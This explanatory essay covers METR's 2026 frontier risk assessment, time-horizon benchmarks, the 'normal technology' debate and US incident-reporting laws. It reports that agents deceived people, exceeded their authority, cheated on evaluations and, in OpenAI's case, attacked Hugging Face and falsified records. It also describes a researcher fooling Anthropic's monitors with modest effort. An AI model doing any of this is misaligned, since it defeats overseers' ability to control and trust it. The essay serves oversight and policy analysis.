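Unlike incident reports, which come after the harm, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to estimate a danger in advance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents that operates by itself without any person's knowledge or approval. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

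METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small operation, but not a highly robust one. They couldn't have hidden a large operation from an active investigation or kept it going once the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

The evidence on means was mixed. Where results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

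To examine opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR judged that the models of early 2026 would have found the same attack very difficult because they had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. That judgment depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

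In its May report, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The Hugging Face attack in July fits that forecast only loosely, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they weren't strictly a rogue deployment.

The assessment was voluntary, and any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. It still had more freedom than in earlier work, because the companies had no right to approve the final report.

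A company's option to drop out unannounced matters most when measuring a trend. If the company with the worst results dropped out of a second round, the remaining three might look safer than the original four, even if all four had become more dangerous.

METR tentatively planned a repeat for late 2026, but a second report on the four companies doesn't appear to have come out by early December. It did publish *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but that addresses a different question, how much AI speeds up one company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the assessment's main result, that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra didn't work on the assessment or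 see the full version.

If that result is right, any safeguard that takes a fixed amount of time now falls further behind the models, which change twice as much during an eight-week laboratory trial as they used to. Outsiders can't check the result properly without the missing evidence.

### When task-length tests reach their ceiling

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

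*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the "50% time horizon", the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty. An agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for eight hours, and usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

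To estimate *h*, testers need tasks that the model fails. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. With only five tasks that long, one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

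Cheating makes the problem worse because the estimate depends on how cheating is scored. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

The trend in time horizons is more dependable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Even a reliable doubling time is hard to interpret, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI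 models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR reported in February 2026 that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly used up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a replacement nine months later. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the length of tasks AI could complete had recently been doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would have grown almost fivefold while METR was preparing longer tests. This is fairly direct evidence that one kind of evaluation fell behind, though it doesn't show that harm grew.

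The new set includes open-ended tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Even so, the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Open-ended tasks are less likely to become too easy for new models, but people have to judge the answers, which makes the tests slower and the scores more subjective.

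### The case for slower risk

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the abilities of AI models are a poor guide to how soon they will have effects. Companies first have to turn a model into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control very capable systems with established methods such as least privilege, monitoring and fail-safes, and that businesses have good commercial reasons to use these methods.

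They later clarified in a September 2025 guide that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable, and that releasing a product to millions of people is different from those people relying on it. That November, they published an article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. Both sides agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. According to Newsroom America's summary of METR's latest results, Kapoor isn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and wants much more work of this kind.

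Data from inside AI companies give the argument some support. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from benchmarks that the best model on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central figure for real research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap may be smaller than it looks, because some of the tasks employees give agents may be impossible, and Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be further ahead.

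A 12-minute horizon is reassuring only if people take it into account. If someone leaves an agent that is unreliable after 12 minutes running overnight with an administrator's password, it is more likely to cause an accident than a better agent would be. So the argument depends on whether organisations withhold permissions until agents have been shown to be reliable enough to have them.

Risk assessors at many regulated businesses refuse to approve agents whose behaviour they can't characterise, and the Bank of England found no systemic risk from financial firms' own use of AI in early 2026. Consumers who let agents spend their money have no one to vet those agents for them.

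The argument is weakest for AI developers themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a research system, before there was any product to spread slowly through the economy. Established methods would probably have stopped them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential and had not used its existing monitors on the tests, even though it knew more about its agents than almost anyone and had a strong commercial reason to avoid the embarrassment.

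Slow institutions are also slow to repair things. A hospital that takes five years to adopt agents is safe from its own agents in the meantime, but it may take just as long to replace an infusion pump with a known flaw. A criminal can use an open-weight model to attack that pump without waiting for any institution's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend investing in resilience partly for this reason, and their argument that risk will grow more slowly is stronger if governments and companies follow that advice.

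### What the new reporting laws will reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, where several of the summer's failures occurred. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an anonymised report on the incidents each year.

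The first report may be short because the law's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. PocketOS and Binance wouldn't have had to report anything, since neither develops frontier models. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack because its agents falsified records, but it is debatable whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

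New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is described by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Because these audits are compulsory, a company can't quietly withdraw from them as it could from METR's assessment.

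Reported incidents will probably rise in 2027 simply because more developers will have to report them, and developers may report the same event to all three states. The first fair comparison will therefore be between 2027 and 2028, and the figures for it may not appear until 2029. If the published summaries include when each incident began, was noticed and stopped, they will greatly improve the data on detection delay. They won't cover the businesses that use agents, including how quickly those businesses install fixes and whether they practice using a backup. The laws don't require developers to publish their total agent-hours, but developers could do so voluntarily. Even a figure rounded to the nearest million hours would let outsiders calculate the number of incidents per agent-hour.
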